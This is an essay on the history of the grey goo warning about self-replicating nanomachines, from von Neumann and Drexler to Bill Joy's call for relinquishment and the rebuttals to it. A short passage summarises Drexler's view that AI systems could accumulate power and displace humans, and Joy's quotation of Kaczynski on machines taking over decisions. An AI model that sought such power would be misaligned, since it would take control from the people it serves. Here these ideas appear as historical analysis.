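# Grey goo: the warning about self-replicating nanomachines, its withdrawal, and what that means for later warnings

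## What self-replicating nanomachines are, and what kind of warning grey goo was

Grey goo is a hypothetical catastrophe in which self-replicating machines, each too small to see, spread through the environment and turn living matter into copies of themselves. Nobody has built such a machine. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler coined the phrase (he spelled it "gray goo") in *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book about what people might build by positioning molecules precisely.

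In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the warning to a wide public. In 2004 Drexler and a co-author, Chris Phoenix, called accidental runaway replication avoidable, though they still held that somebody could cause it on purpose. Drexler, the person most closely tied to the warning, had largely stopped making it, although no experiment had shown it false. This raises the question of whether a warning that fades in this way makes later warnings of unprecedented disasters easier or harder to believe.

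### Machines at the scale of atoms

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. According to *Just How Small Is “Nano”?*, a page from the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick, a strand of human DNA is 2.5 nanometres across, and a gold atom is about a third of a nanometre across. A machine 100 nanometres wide would be roughly 300 gold atoms across, so its designer would have to think of its parts as arrangements of individual atoms.

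Physicists were speculating about very small machinery long before Drexler. Richard Feynman (1960), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the text of a talk he gave at Caltech on 29 December 1959, asked how far the laws of physics would let people shrink the things they make. He calculated that all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin if shrunk 25,000 times. He then proposed a way to make tiny tools. An operator would pull levers that drive mechanical hands at a quarter of normal size, and use those hands to make quarter-size tools and ten more sets of hands, each a quarter the size of the last. Repeating this six times would bring the scale to about 1/4,000 and the number of sets to a million. Materials would cost next to nothing, because a billion lathes at that scale contain less than 2 percent of the metal in one ordinary lathe. Feynman wanted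 "a billion tiny factories, models of each other", all drilling and stamping at once.

He expected trouble as parts got smaller. Molecular attraction makes small parts stick together, so a nut unscrewed from its bolt would not drop off. But he could see no physical law against arranging atoms one by one, as long as the arrangement was chemically stable.

Feynman gave no warning in the talk and described no machine that copies itself. The mechanical hands he described multiply tenfold each round, but each round produces smaller, different machines. The process can't continue without people to design each step, improve the precision of the tools and work the levers.

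### Machines that copy themselves

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician, worked out the theory of self-copying in lectures in 1948 and 1949. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, so it seems that any machine could make only things simpler than itself. Yet living organisms make others as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complicated ones. Von Neumann proposed that a machine needs more than some critical number of parts, which he guessed was in the millions, to build another as complicated as itself. With too few parts, it can build only simpler ones.

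He imagined the machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple loose parts. It has a builder, A, which follows a coded description of any object and assembles that object. It has a copier, B, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller, C, which switches the other two on and off. Attached to the whole is a tape, T, which holds the description of A, B and C themselves. Reproduction then runs in three steps:

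1. B takes in the tape and produces fresh copies of it.
2. A follows one of the copies, using it up as it goes, and builds a new A + B + C.
3. C fixes a spare copy to the new machine and cuts the machine loose.

The number of copies in the first step matters more than it seems to. If B makes two, the builder uses up one and the offspring carries off the other, so the parent has no tape left and cannot breed again. There is only ever one fertile machine. If B makes three, parent and offspring each keep a tape:

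(A + B + C) + T → 2 × [(A + B + C) + T]

From there the numbers can double with every round.

A machine that had to carry a complete picture of itself would need a picture of the picture, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using the tape in two ways. The builder follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The historical study *From Idea to Reality* compares this to a Lego kit that can read, carry out and copy its own manual, which is also made of Lego.

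A random copying error in the stretch of tape that describes A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile. But von Neumann also let the machine carry a fourth component, D, for any other job, and a change in the description of D passes to every later generation. His replicator could therefore evolve, as he intended. The same ability later worried people who feared that nanomachines might drift away from their designs.

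The scheme is far from a working device. *From Idea to Reality* explains that von Neumann left out fuel and energy and gave the machine no means of repairing itself. Its parts are also supplied ready-made. He knew that a replicator's success depends on its surroundings. Writing of living organisms, he remarked that if one came into existence by accident, "there will be many of them, at least if the milieu is reasonable" (reprinted in *From Idea to Reality*). Much of the later argument over grey goo is about whether soil, sea water or a leaf would be a reasonable milieu for an artificial machine, supplying both its fuel and its parts.

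Von Neumann's builder was universal, meaning that it could make anything for which someone supplied a description. Grey goo would not need this ability. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, notes that universality is far more than a machine needs just to replicate. Bacteria, for example, copy themselves but cannot build a lathe.

Other people soon proposed replicators that could work outside a stocked tank. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore described "artificial living plants", machines that would stand on the seashore, take their materials from air, water and soil, run on sunlight and copy themselves until people harvested them. A NASA summer study in 1980 produced a plan for a factory on the Moon that would build more factories. These were large machines, and their inventors presented them as sources of wealth. Stanisław Lem's novel *The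 Invincible* (1964) had already presented a darker possibility, a planet ruled by swarms of tiny self-replicating machines. In 1986 Drexler combined Feynman's idea of building at a tiny scale with von Neumann's idea of machines that copy themselves, and warned about the result in a work of non-fiction.

### What doubling does

Suppose a factory makes one machine a day. After 30 days there are 30 machines. Now suppose that a single machine takes a day to copy itself and that every copy does the same. There are 2 after one day, 4 after two and 8 after three. After 10 days there are 1,024, after 20 days a little over a million, and after 30 days a little over a billion. In general, if each doubling takes a time *d*, then N₀ machines become

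N = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

after a time *t*. Mathematicians call this exponential growth, because the time sits in the exponent.

Small size gives much less protection than people might expect. A replicator that weighs a thousand times less than another needs only ten more doublings to reach the same total weight, since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Exponential growth is also easy to overlook until late. If the machines double daily and their surroundings hold just enough material for the billion that exist on day 30, they have used only about 3 percent of it by day 25 and half by day 29.

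The formula holds only while every copy finds material and energy and works as fast as its parent did. Bacteria in a fresh flask multiply this way for some hours, then stop because they run out of food or foul their surroundings. People accept the arithmetic of doubling, but they have disputed whether anyone can build such a machine, how quickly it could copy itself outdoors, and what would stop it.

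### Two meanings of "nanotechnology"

The word "nanotechnology" has caused much of the trouble. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined it in 1974 for very precise machining and semiconductor processing. In 1986 Drexler used it for something far more ambitious, building products by positioning molecules mechanically, which is called molecular manufacturing. Its central device would be the assembler, a molecular machine that puts reactive molecules in place under program control. Nobody has built an assembler or a molecular manufacturing system.

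Meanwhile chemists, physicists and materials scientists were getting better at making and measuring ordinary things with very fine structure, and used the same word for their work. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded in 1986 to promote his idea, researchers, companies, journalists and funding agencies stretched the term to cover almost any technology that exploits structure on a scale of nanometres to hundreds of nanometres. By 1992, according to Nanotechnology Now's *nanotechnology history*, Drexler was already saying "molecular nanotechnology" or "molecular manufacturing" to distinguish his proposal.

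Government money went to nanotechnology in the broader sense. The United States set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in 2001 to study matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials behave in unusual and useful ways. The Foresight Institute complains that the large majority of the support went to goals other than atomically precise manufacturing. The initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* puts the total since 2001 at over $45 billion, including a record request of $2.2 billion for 2025. The request for 2026 fell to $1.45 billion, according to the *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget*.

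A coating made with nanometre-scale particles may raise a fair question about what happens when workers breathe them in, but the particles cannot copy themselves. Someone who hears that nanotechnology might devour the biosphere, and then learns that the government spends more than a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology, could easily conclude that the money funds machines capable of doing so. A chemist working on coatings has good reason to be annoyed when asked about this danger and to dismiss it, whether or not she has thought about assemblers.

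Drexler's side also had a grievance. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, argued that the broad definition let specialists "infuse unrelated research with the Feynman mystique", and that the resulting coalition then obscured the original vision, partly because its members feared public concern about the dangers. The Foresight Institute's *from nanotech to zettatech* similarly traces the public's main fears to the older meaning, while the research community had settled on the newer one. Both sources are interested parties, but an article in The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society, describes the same split from outside, between people who saw a new branch of materials science and people who expected a transformed world. It adds that many in the first group thought Drexler's version was bunk.

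In *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (2008), Christopher Toumey asked whether Feynman's talk had really inspired nanotechnology or whether later enthusiasts had read it back into the history. He sided mostly with the sceptics. In Nanowerk's *Feynman and nanotechnology*, he reports that publishers printed the talk six times in its first three years, but that the scientific literature then practically ignored it for about two decades. Serious interest became noticeable only in the early 1990s, when the word "nanotechnology" had begun to carry prestige. According to his analysis, the talk did not influence the inventors of scanning probe microscopes, which are among the field's most important instruments.

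### A warning with no precedent

Most disaster warnings draw on past cases. An engineer who warns of a flood, for example, can estimate how often floods come from earlier ones on the same river. Drexler's warning about grey goo was an unobserved-catastrophe warning, meaning that the disaster had no precedent and the case for it had to rest on argument, calculation or analogy. He argued that designed machines might outcompete evolved organisms, calculated the effect of repeated doubling, and compared the machines to microbes and pests that people already struggle to control.

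Such a warning is hard to check against events, and this one is harder still because it is conditional. If someone releases a replicator that can feed itself in the wild, it may consume the living world. Nobody has yet released one, so forty years without grey goo are almost no evidence about what would happen if someone did. They do indicate that assemblers are hard to build or that few people have seriously tried.

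A warning of this kind can end in four ways:

- Confirmed: the disaster happens, or a smaller version of it happens through the mechanism the warning described.
- Refuted: someone shows by experiment or sound calculation that the mechanism cannot work, or the stated conditions arise and the harm does not follow.
- Averted: people take precautions because of the warning, and there is good independent reason to think the harm would have come without them.
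- Withdrawn: the people who gave the warning stop giving it, although no evidence has refuted it and no event has tested it.

A refuted warning and an averted disaster can look the same, because in both cases nothing happens. Telling them apart requires judging what would have happened without the precautions, and people who paid for the precautions may judge differently from people who recommended them. Withdrawal differs from the other endings because it is something the people who gave the warning do. They may have found a mistake, or they may have found that the warning was doing them more harm than good, so a true warning can be withdrawn as readily as a false one.

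Grey goo does not fall neatly under a single heading. The chemist Richard Smalley held that assemblers were impossible, which, if he was right, would count as a refutation. Drexler and Phoenix set aside the accidental version and kept the deliberate one. The main events ran as follows:

- 1986: K. Eric Drexler, *Engines of Creation*
- November 1986: *Omni* magazine, article on Drexler's nanotechnology
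- 1992: Drexler, *Nanosystems*
- April 2000: Bill Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in *Wired*
- April 2000: Robert Freitas, "Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators"
- 2001: US National Nanotechnology Initiative
- September 2001: Richard Smalley, "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", in *Scientific American*
- November 2002: Michael Crichton, *Prey* (a novel)
- December 2003: Drexler and Smalley, exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*
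- June 2004: Chris Phoenix and Drexler, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing"
- 29 July 2004: Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*
- 2006: US National Academies, *A Matter of Size*

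## The 1986 warning in Engines of Creation

The grey goo warning grew out of two passages in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. In chapter 4, which is about manufacturing, he worked out how fast a replicator could multiply and treated fast copying as good news. Until chapter 11, he did not ask what such machines might do if they got loose.

### One copy every thousand seconds

The replicator in chapter 4 resembles a factory shrunk to the size of a cell. Conveyors carry molecules to assembler arms, each about a hundred atoms long, and a device reads instructions from a tape and triggers the arms' movements.

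Drexler estimated the machine's size by adding up its parts. An assembler, meaning one arm and the box that drives it, would contain about a million atoms. A reasonable design would need several arms to build and several more to hold the work, plus tape readers, chemical processors and a simple mechanical computer of about 100 million atoms. The total came to less than 150 million atoms, which he raised to a billion to leave a margin for error.

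He assumed that the machine would place a million atoms per second. Fast enzymes such as carbonic anhydrase already process almost a million molecules a second, and small things move quickly. An assembler arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and so, he reasoned, could swing about fifty million times faster. A million movements a second would then be like a person moving an arm once a minute. The copying time follows:

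10⁹ atoms ÷ 10⁶ atoms per second = 1,000 seconds

That is nearly 17 minutes, roughly what a bacterium needs under good conditions.

Drexler then imagined the replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. If only the original machine made copies, there would be 36 of them after ten hours and about three million after a century, enough for "a respectable speck". If every copy also copied itself, the number would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736. Drexler wrote that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day, outweigh the Earth in less than two days, and outweigh the Sun and all the planets combined in another four hours.

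These later figures are easy to check. If the atoms are mostly carbon, a billion of them weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and the rest is a matter of counting doublings:

| Total weight of replicators | Doublings needed | Time at 1,000 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 milligrams (the 68 billion) | 36 | 10 hours |
| 1 kilogram | about 55 | 15 hours |
| 1 metric ton | about 65 | 18 hours |
| The Earth | about 138 | 38 hours |
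| The Sun | about 156 | 43 hours |

Drexler's figures are correct apart from a small error in the last one. The Sun has about 333,000 times the Earth's mass, so growing from the Earth's mass to the Sun's would take about five hours, not four.

These times are proportional to how long each copy takes. With the tighter estimate of 150 million atoms, each copy would take 150 seconds and the replicators would outweigh the Earth in about six hours. If the arms instead worked a hundred times more slowly than Drexler assumed, they would take a little over five months. Even if his speed estimate were far too high, the growth would still be alarmingly fast, as long as the replicators never ran out of food.

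Drexler wrote that the replicators would outweigh the Sun and planets only "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before". A bottle holding a kilogram of usable material would be empty after about 15 hours. The example shows how fast replicators multiply when somebody supplies suitable parts and fuel, but it gives no reason to think that they could find their own in a field.

Drexler believed that machines could live off ordinary materials. He described disassemblers that would break down rock, solar collectors that would supply energy, and "seeds" from which foresters might grow spaceships out of soil, air and sunlight. But he did not calculate how fast such machines could work. He also noted that fast assembly gives off heat. Arms that laid down a slab a metre thick in a day would release enough heat from each square metre to cook hundreds of steaks, and might burn out the machinery.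 He did not apply that limit to replicators at large, as Robert Freitas did in 2000.

### From better devices to a dead biosphere

Drexler ended chapter 10 by complaining that other people's warnings of "bogus limits" discredited the idea of limits, which people would need, and distracted attention from real problems. He considered people who worry about technology a scarce resource and did not want them to waste their efforts. He opened chapter 11 with his own warning that replicating assemblers and thinking machines "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

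Evolution has left every organism building itself with DNA, RNA and ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins. Drexler reasoned that because assemblers could build everything ribosomes can and more, replicators made with assemblers could do everything living things do and more. Early transistorised computers soon beat the best vacuum-tube computers because they used better devices, and he argued that early replicators could beat the most advanced organisms for the same reason.

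Drexler gave two examples. Artificial "plants" with "leaves" no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986 could outcompete real plants and crowd the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen, multiply quickly and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

This has some force as a claim about what is possible. If ribosomes can make a bacterium, it would be odd if a more versatile builder could never make anything hardier. The computer analogy is much weaker. Transistorised computers won because engineers designed them, customers bought them and power stations supplied their electricity. A replicator in a meadow would have no such help. A solar cell converts sunlight more efficiently than a leaf, but a plant also builds itself out of air, water and soil, repairs itself and spreads its seed. An artificial plant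 would have to do all of that and still be more efficient.

Drexler partly conceded the point a few pages later, when he wrote that replicators "need not have the elementary survival skills" that evolution has given to cells. Engineers would design them from scratch and could leave those skills out. A replicator could therefore devour the living world only if somebody had given it, on purpose or through great carelessness, the ability to survive outdoors.

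Drexler also wrote that dangerous replicators could easily be too tough, too small and too fast to stop "at least if we made no preparation", and added that people have trouble enough controlling viruses and fruit flies. The condition about preparation makes the passage read as the introduction to a case for taking precautions rather than as a prophecy, and most of the rest of the chapter is about what those precautions might be.

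Drexler reported that the "cognoscenti of nanotechnology", then a very small group, already called this the "gray goo problem". The replicators need not be grey or gooey. He liked the phrase because it suggested that machines could wipe out every living thing and still be duller than one kind of weed, and that evolutionary success would not make them valuable.

Drexler concluded that people could not risk "certain kinds of accidents" with replicating assemblers. In principle, the escape of a single machine of the wrong kind from one laboratory could cause such an accident. But he thought containing simple replicators would be "no great challenge", because they would have no intelligence and nobody would design them to run wild. He thought it would be harder to keep assemblers from thieves and hostile governments, because intelligent opponents would look for ways around every safeguard.

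### Thinking machines and powerful states

The chapter turns to artificial intelligence (AI) directly after grey goo, and Drexler's argument has the same structure. He held that evolution has left brains stuck, as it has cells, and that designed machines could go further. AI systems working together might out-think whole societies and "accumulate enough knowledge and power to displace us". He also expected AI systems that could build better AI systems, leading to an explosion of capability whose effects would be hard to foresee. As with replicators, he argued that the danger depended on a failure to prepare.

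His remedy was to build AI systems out of many independent parts that check one another, as scientists check one another's claims. Some parts would act like a conscience, rejecting proposed actions on ethical grounds. He argued by analogy that people could make AI systems trustworthy, "at least by human standards", but did not say how to test whether such a conscience worked.

Drexler gave more space to governments than to either kind of runaway machine. He argued that replicators could be more potent than nuclear weapons, because bombs require rare isotopes and a lot of hardware, while destroying all life with replicators would take "only a single speck made of ordinary elements". A state could also use them as programmable germs, or fill the environment with tiny surveillance devices. Rulers have always needed their subjects' labour, so even a cruel government has had a reason to keep them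 alive. A state with assemblers and advanced AI would not need workers, and Drexler feared that a totalitarian one might eliminate them.

### Sealed laboratories and active shields

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle trace fears that self-copying machines would get out of control to at least the 1910s, but they credit Drexler's book with the first discussion of safeguards for replicators built from molecules. Most of these safeguards rely on the designer leaving things out.

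Drexler proposed replicators with built-in counters that would stop them after a fixed number of copies. Others would work only with a synthetic "vitamin" or under bizarre conditions found only in the laboratory. He also wanted to prevent them from evolving, which von Neumann had deliberately allowed his machine to do. Each replicator would carry several copies of its instructions, compare them and correct any errors.

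Drexler illustrated the value of such spare copies with a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. By his figures, a bridge with six cables would last about ten years and one with ten would last over ten million years. According to a note in the web edition, a reader later found a problem with these calculations. The principle is sound as long as the cables fail independently. A shared design error would defeat every spare at once, so Drexler recommended testing and independent designs.

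Safe replicators would not satisfy everyone, since scientists and engineers would want assemblers that they could program freely. Drexler proposed two devices:

- **Limited assemblers** would make only the products that their builders had programmed into them. They would either not copy themselves at all or do so a fixed number of times. People could have cheap houses, cars and computers without ever owning a machine that could make a dangerous replicator.
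- **Sealed assembler laboratories** would be thumb-sized objects that plug into a computer, with a work space inside no wider than a human hair. Users could build anything there, including voracious replicators, and receive information about the results. If anyone tried to break in, sensors would set off a charge that heated the contents past the melting point of any substance, while a diamond shell contained the blast.

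After a public safety review, designs from the sealed laboratories could go to the limited assemblers for production. Drexler expected this arrangement to weaken the motive for developing assemblers independently. He also suggested that whoever built the first assemblers should destroy the records of how they did it. He called these measures delaying tactics, because somebody would eventually succeed anyway.

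Drexler proposed "active shields" for the long term. These nanomachines would patrol the environment and attack dangerous replicators the way white blood cells attack bacteria. Engineers and hobbyists would develop them by pitting attacking and defending machines against each other inside sealed laboratories, then test the best shields in Earth-like environments in space.

This is the least secure part of the plan, for reasons Drexler gave himself. Dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than defences against them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Building the defences would also require assemblers, so people could make dangerous replicators before they could make the defences. He thought no amount of foresight would remove this period of danger. Getting through it safely would depend on the "leading force", his term for whichever organisation got to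 assemblers first, being both trustworthy and far enough ahead to take its time. He admitted that nobody could yet describe either the threats or the defences accurately, and he relied on the example of immune systems to argue that a defence was possible.

### Why he did not want to stop the research

In the following chapter Drexler argued that refusing to develop these technologies would not stop them. If individual researchers held back, others would carry on. If a democracy banned the work, a more repressive state would take the lead. He thought this worse than giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, because people can still resist a state that has only nuclear weapons, which cannot occupy a country, but a state with replicators or advanced AI could rule or exterminate them.

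Drexler considered a worldwide ban more promising but still almost impossible, partly because there is no clear place to draw the line. Nuclear weapons need particular isotopes of rare metals, while ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical or commercial benefits. Inspectors would also struggle to find machines too small to see. Imposing a ban by force would mean conquering countries that had nuclear weapons and then trusting the conqueror to police the world forever.

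Drexler did see a use for opposition, because activists could press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay", which would hold back the most dangerous steps until defences were ready. Meanwhile the democracies would keep their lead, be as open as they could and perhaps invite the Soviet Union to take part. His case against a ban is strongest if several powers are close to building an assembler. If nobody is close, a pause would sacrifice much less, and the argument that a rival will rush ahead is much less urgent.

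### Two paragraphs and a magazine article

Although the term "gray goo" later became famous, it appears in only two paragraphs of the book and a note. Much of the rest is about what people would gain, such as cheap goods, repaired cells and rocket engines grown in vats. In his foreword, the MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky told readers to expect effects on wealth and poverty, health and sickness, and peace and war, but he did not mention runaway replicators. The book received only two major reviews, and a *New York Times* reviewer called it a hopeful forecast.

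*Omni*, a mass-circulation magazine that mixed science with science fiction, brought the phrase to a much larger audience with an article on molecular machines in November 1986. Drexler later said the issue popularised both "gray goo" and "nanotechnology". His account places the start of the alarm outside his own book, but the timing makes it plausible. If he is right, many readers learned of nanotechnology and its worst imaginable outcome from the same magazine.

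The phrase "grey goo" spread more easily than Drexler's argument. University of Toronto Magazine describes the scenario as a "theoretical extreme" that took hold among science-fiction writers and became closely, and many say unfairly, associated with nanotechnology. In the magazine's summary, the replicators eat every living thing and leave grey goo behind. In Drexler's book, the replicators themselves are the goo, and they win only against people who have not prepared.

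According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, many scientists did not take Drexler's wider proposal seriously because he had described nearly indestructible synthetic microbes, and they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. By 2004 Drexler wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

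## Bill Joy's 2000 essay and his proposal to give up the technology

Bill Joy read *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s, and Drexler's promise of cheap abundance left him cheerful and calm. He liked to ask people to use nanotechnology to make a vampire and, for extra credit, an antidote. Physicists later persuaded him that the technology might never work, or at least not soon, and he went back to software. When he reread the book in 1999, he was dismayed at how little he had remembered about the dangers it described. Joy told this story in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), published in the April issue of *Wired*, before proposing that people stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

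### From a hotel bar to self-replication

Joy dated his unease to a conference in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting in the hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, joined them and resumed an argument from an earlier panel. Kurzweil held that technology was accelerating and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such ideas as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record. Kurzweil gave him part of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

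One passage in it troubled Joy most. The writer supposed that computer scientists would build machines able to do everything better than people, and saw two possible outcomes. If the machines made the decisions, people would slowly become so dependent on them that switching them off would amount to suicide. If people kept control, a small elite would hold it and would no longer need anybody else's work. The elite might then exterminate everyone else, let them die out, or keep them as contented as domestic animals. Drexler had feared that a state with assemblers might do much the same.

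The reader learns only on the next page that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning. He discussed it with Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose scientific knowledge he respected more than anyone else's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

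Joy linked nanomachines to robots and engineered organisms because all three could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, "but one bot can become many". He had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying can at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. He feared that in the new technologies it would do damage in the physical world.

He also argued that far more people would be able to cause such damage. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. Individuals and small groups could misuse genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR, in his shorthand) with knowledge alone, because these technologies would not require large facilities or rare materials. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

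These arguments distinguish GNR from nuclear bombs more clearly than from germs. Smallpox also copies itself, so the difference would be how easily somebody could make something that does. Joy could point to laboratories that were already altering genes, but nobody knew what equipment it would take to build an assembler, and that equipment could be expensive even if the ingredients were cheap.

### Grey goo as a laboratory accident

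Joy changed his mind about nanotechnology in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy expected the field to make a great deal of money and draw investment into every kind of nanotechnology. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years", but no assembler had been built by 2020. Progress with molecular circuits was poor evidence of progress with assemblers, because a molecule that switches a current cannot pick up another molecule and put it in place.

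Joy quoted Drexler's two paragraphs on the "gray goo problem" nearly whole, including the caveat that preparation might make the replicators stoppable, and added little of his own. He wrote that grey goo would be a depressing end to the human adventure, far worse than fire or ice, and that it "could stem from a simple laboratory accident". He did not mention Drexler's opinion that simple replicators would be easy to contain, or estimate how fast they could spread outdoors. Robert Freitas attempted that estimate the same month, partly in response to Joy.

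Joy thought some of Drexler's safeguards were naive. He discussed one of them, the active shield, and thought nothing could prevent it from developing an autoimmune disorder and attacking the biosphere itself. He also thought nobody could build defences in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threat. This is a serious objection to machines patrolling the open environment, but it hardly applies to sealed laboratories or replicators that need a synthetic vitamin, which Drexler had also proposed.

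### The lesson of the atomic scientists

Joy used the Manhattan Project as evidence of how scientists behave around a dangerous technology. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues had worked on the atomic bomb because they feared Hitler would get one, yet they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this to momentum, since the first test was nearly ready. He quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought the Americans had dropped the bomb because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no". The United Nations received the Baruch Plan for international control in 1946 but never adopted it. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both it and the United States had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy concluded that the chance to control a technology comes early and does not last.

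One episode from that history closely resembles grey goo. Before the first test, Edward Teller's calculations suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, which would also have been a disaster with no precedent. In Joy's account, a revised calculation reduced the danger to three chances in a million, and Teller later dismissed it entirely. The policy scholar James Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, described that number as the level of risk at which Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's mentor, would rather have lost the war to the Nazis, and said the team had shown before the test that ignition was impossible. In both accounts, the physicists had a narrow question that they could answer by calculation, whereas Joy's warning covered three fields and several decades and could not have been settled that way.

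### What people would have to give up

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He did not list them. He thought golden rice, a crop with built-in vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took care, and his main fear about genetic engineering was that somebody would create a plague. He left open whether people should stop building nanoscale assemblers, stop designing them, or stop the work on molecular electronics that he expected to lead to them. He wrote that if people could agree on what they wanted and where they were headed, they might understand what they should give up.

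Joy was more definite about enforcement. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. Under relinquishment, inspectors would have to monitor companies as well as governments, and computer networks as well as buildings, on an unprecedented scale. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. Companies would also have to reveal proprietary information, so he suggested new forms of intellectual property protection. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if they would suffer badly for it.

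Joy gave a good argument against his own proposal. He wrote that the difficulty of verification is proportional to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work, and he conceded that GNR technologies do not divide clearly into military and commercial uses. His best precedent was also weaker than he suggested. According to Hughes, the 1972 treaty had no means of investigation or enforcement, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. In 2001 the United States abandoned talks on adding inspections, partly to protect the secrets of its biotechnology companies, an obstacle Joy had named a year earlier.

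### Why people listened

Joy had helped to build the computer industry he now wanted to slow down. He wrote software that became the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, co-founded Sun Microsystems, designed microprocessors and worked on the technology behind Java. In 1997 President Clinton appointed him to co-chair a committee advising on information technology, according to a note to Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*. In a news report on 13 March, the journalist John Markoff (2000) called him an "unlikely prophet" who was breaking ranks with a self-congratulatory industry. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, thought that Joy's warnings were not entirely new and that they drew attention because of his credibility. He compared the reaction to the stir when George Soros, who had made a fortune from currency trading, criticised the excesses of capitalism.

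A warning from someone like Joy is less likely to come from dislike of technology or a wish for attention. But Joy was an authority on computers, not chemistry, and he admitted that he came to the subject as a generalist. He had first believed physicists who doubted that nanotechnology would work, and then another physicist, Hasslacher, who told him of a breakthrough in circuits. Readers who trusted Joy's judgement on assemblers were therefore relying on Hasslacher's judgement on circuits.

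Wired News ran a piece headlined "Valley to Bill Joy: 'Zzzzzzz'". The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called the essay a landmark but doubted that the inspection scheme was practical.

### Narrow bans, and whether a leaky ban is worth having

A conversation with Kurzweil had started Joy worrying, and Kurzweil agreed with him about the dangers, although he thought self-replicating nanomachines were probably more than two decades away. He often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But Kurzweil objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nobody could close down nanotechnology, because it was the result of countless separate efforts to make things smaller, and that a ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise.

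Ray Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Nanotechnologists would agree not to make machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, a rule the Foresight Institute had already proposed. They might also agree not to make replicators that contain their own instructions. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist who had worked with Drexler, had designed a "broadcast architecture" in which each machine would have to get its instructions from a central server.

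Rules like these could prevent most accidents, because a replicator that has escaped from its server cannot copy itself. They would not stop somebody from deliberately building one that carries its own instructions. Kurzweil therefore also wanted regulators, defensive "immune" technologies and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. As evidence that defences can keep up, he cited computer viruses, which he estimated did damage worth less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers. The analogy overstates the defenders' chances, because people can lose thousands of computers to a virus, restore their files and improve their defences, but they might not survive to do the same if grey goo spread as fast as Drexler feared. Kurzweil expected people to respond much more vigorously to a lethal threat, but that helps only if they have time to respond.

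Merkle challenged Joy in person on 1 April 2000, at a Stanford symposium that the writer Douglas Hofstadter had organised on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity. According to an attendee's report, Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, Merkle argued that people should first do more research to find out whether nanotechnology favours attack or defence. Joy asked him whether biological weapons favour attack or defence, and Merkle gave an embarrassed reply. In another eyewitness account, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Joy asked about nanotechnology itself, but there too Merkle avoided answering. If Drexler was right that defences would be harder to design, attackers would have the advantage at first, which helps Joy's case more than Merkle's.

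Merkle made a better argument in an interview with a computing magazine, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*. He said a ban that is 99.99 percent effective "is not effective at all", because it leaves the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignore it.

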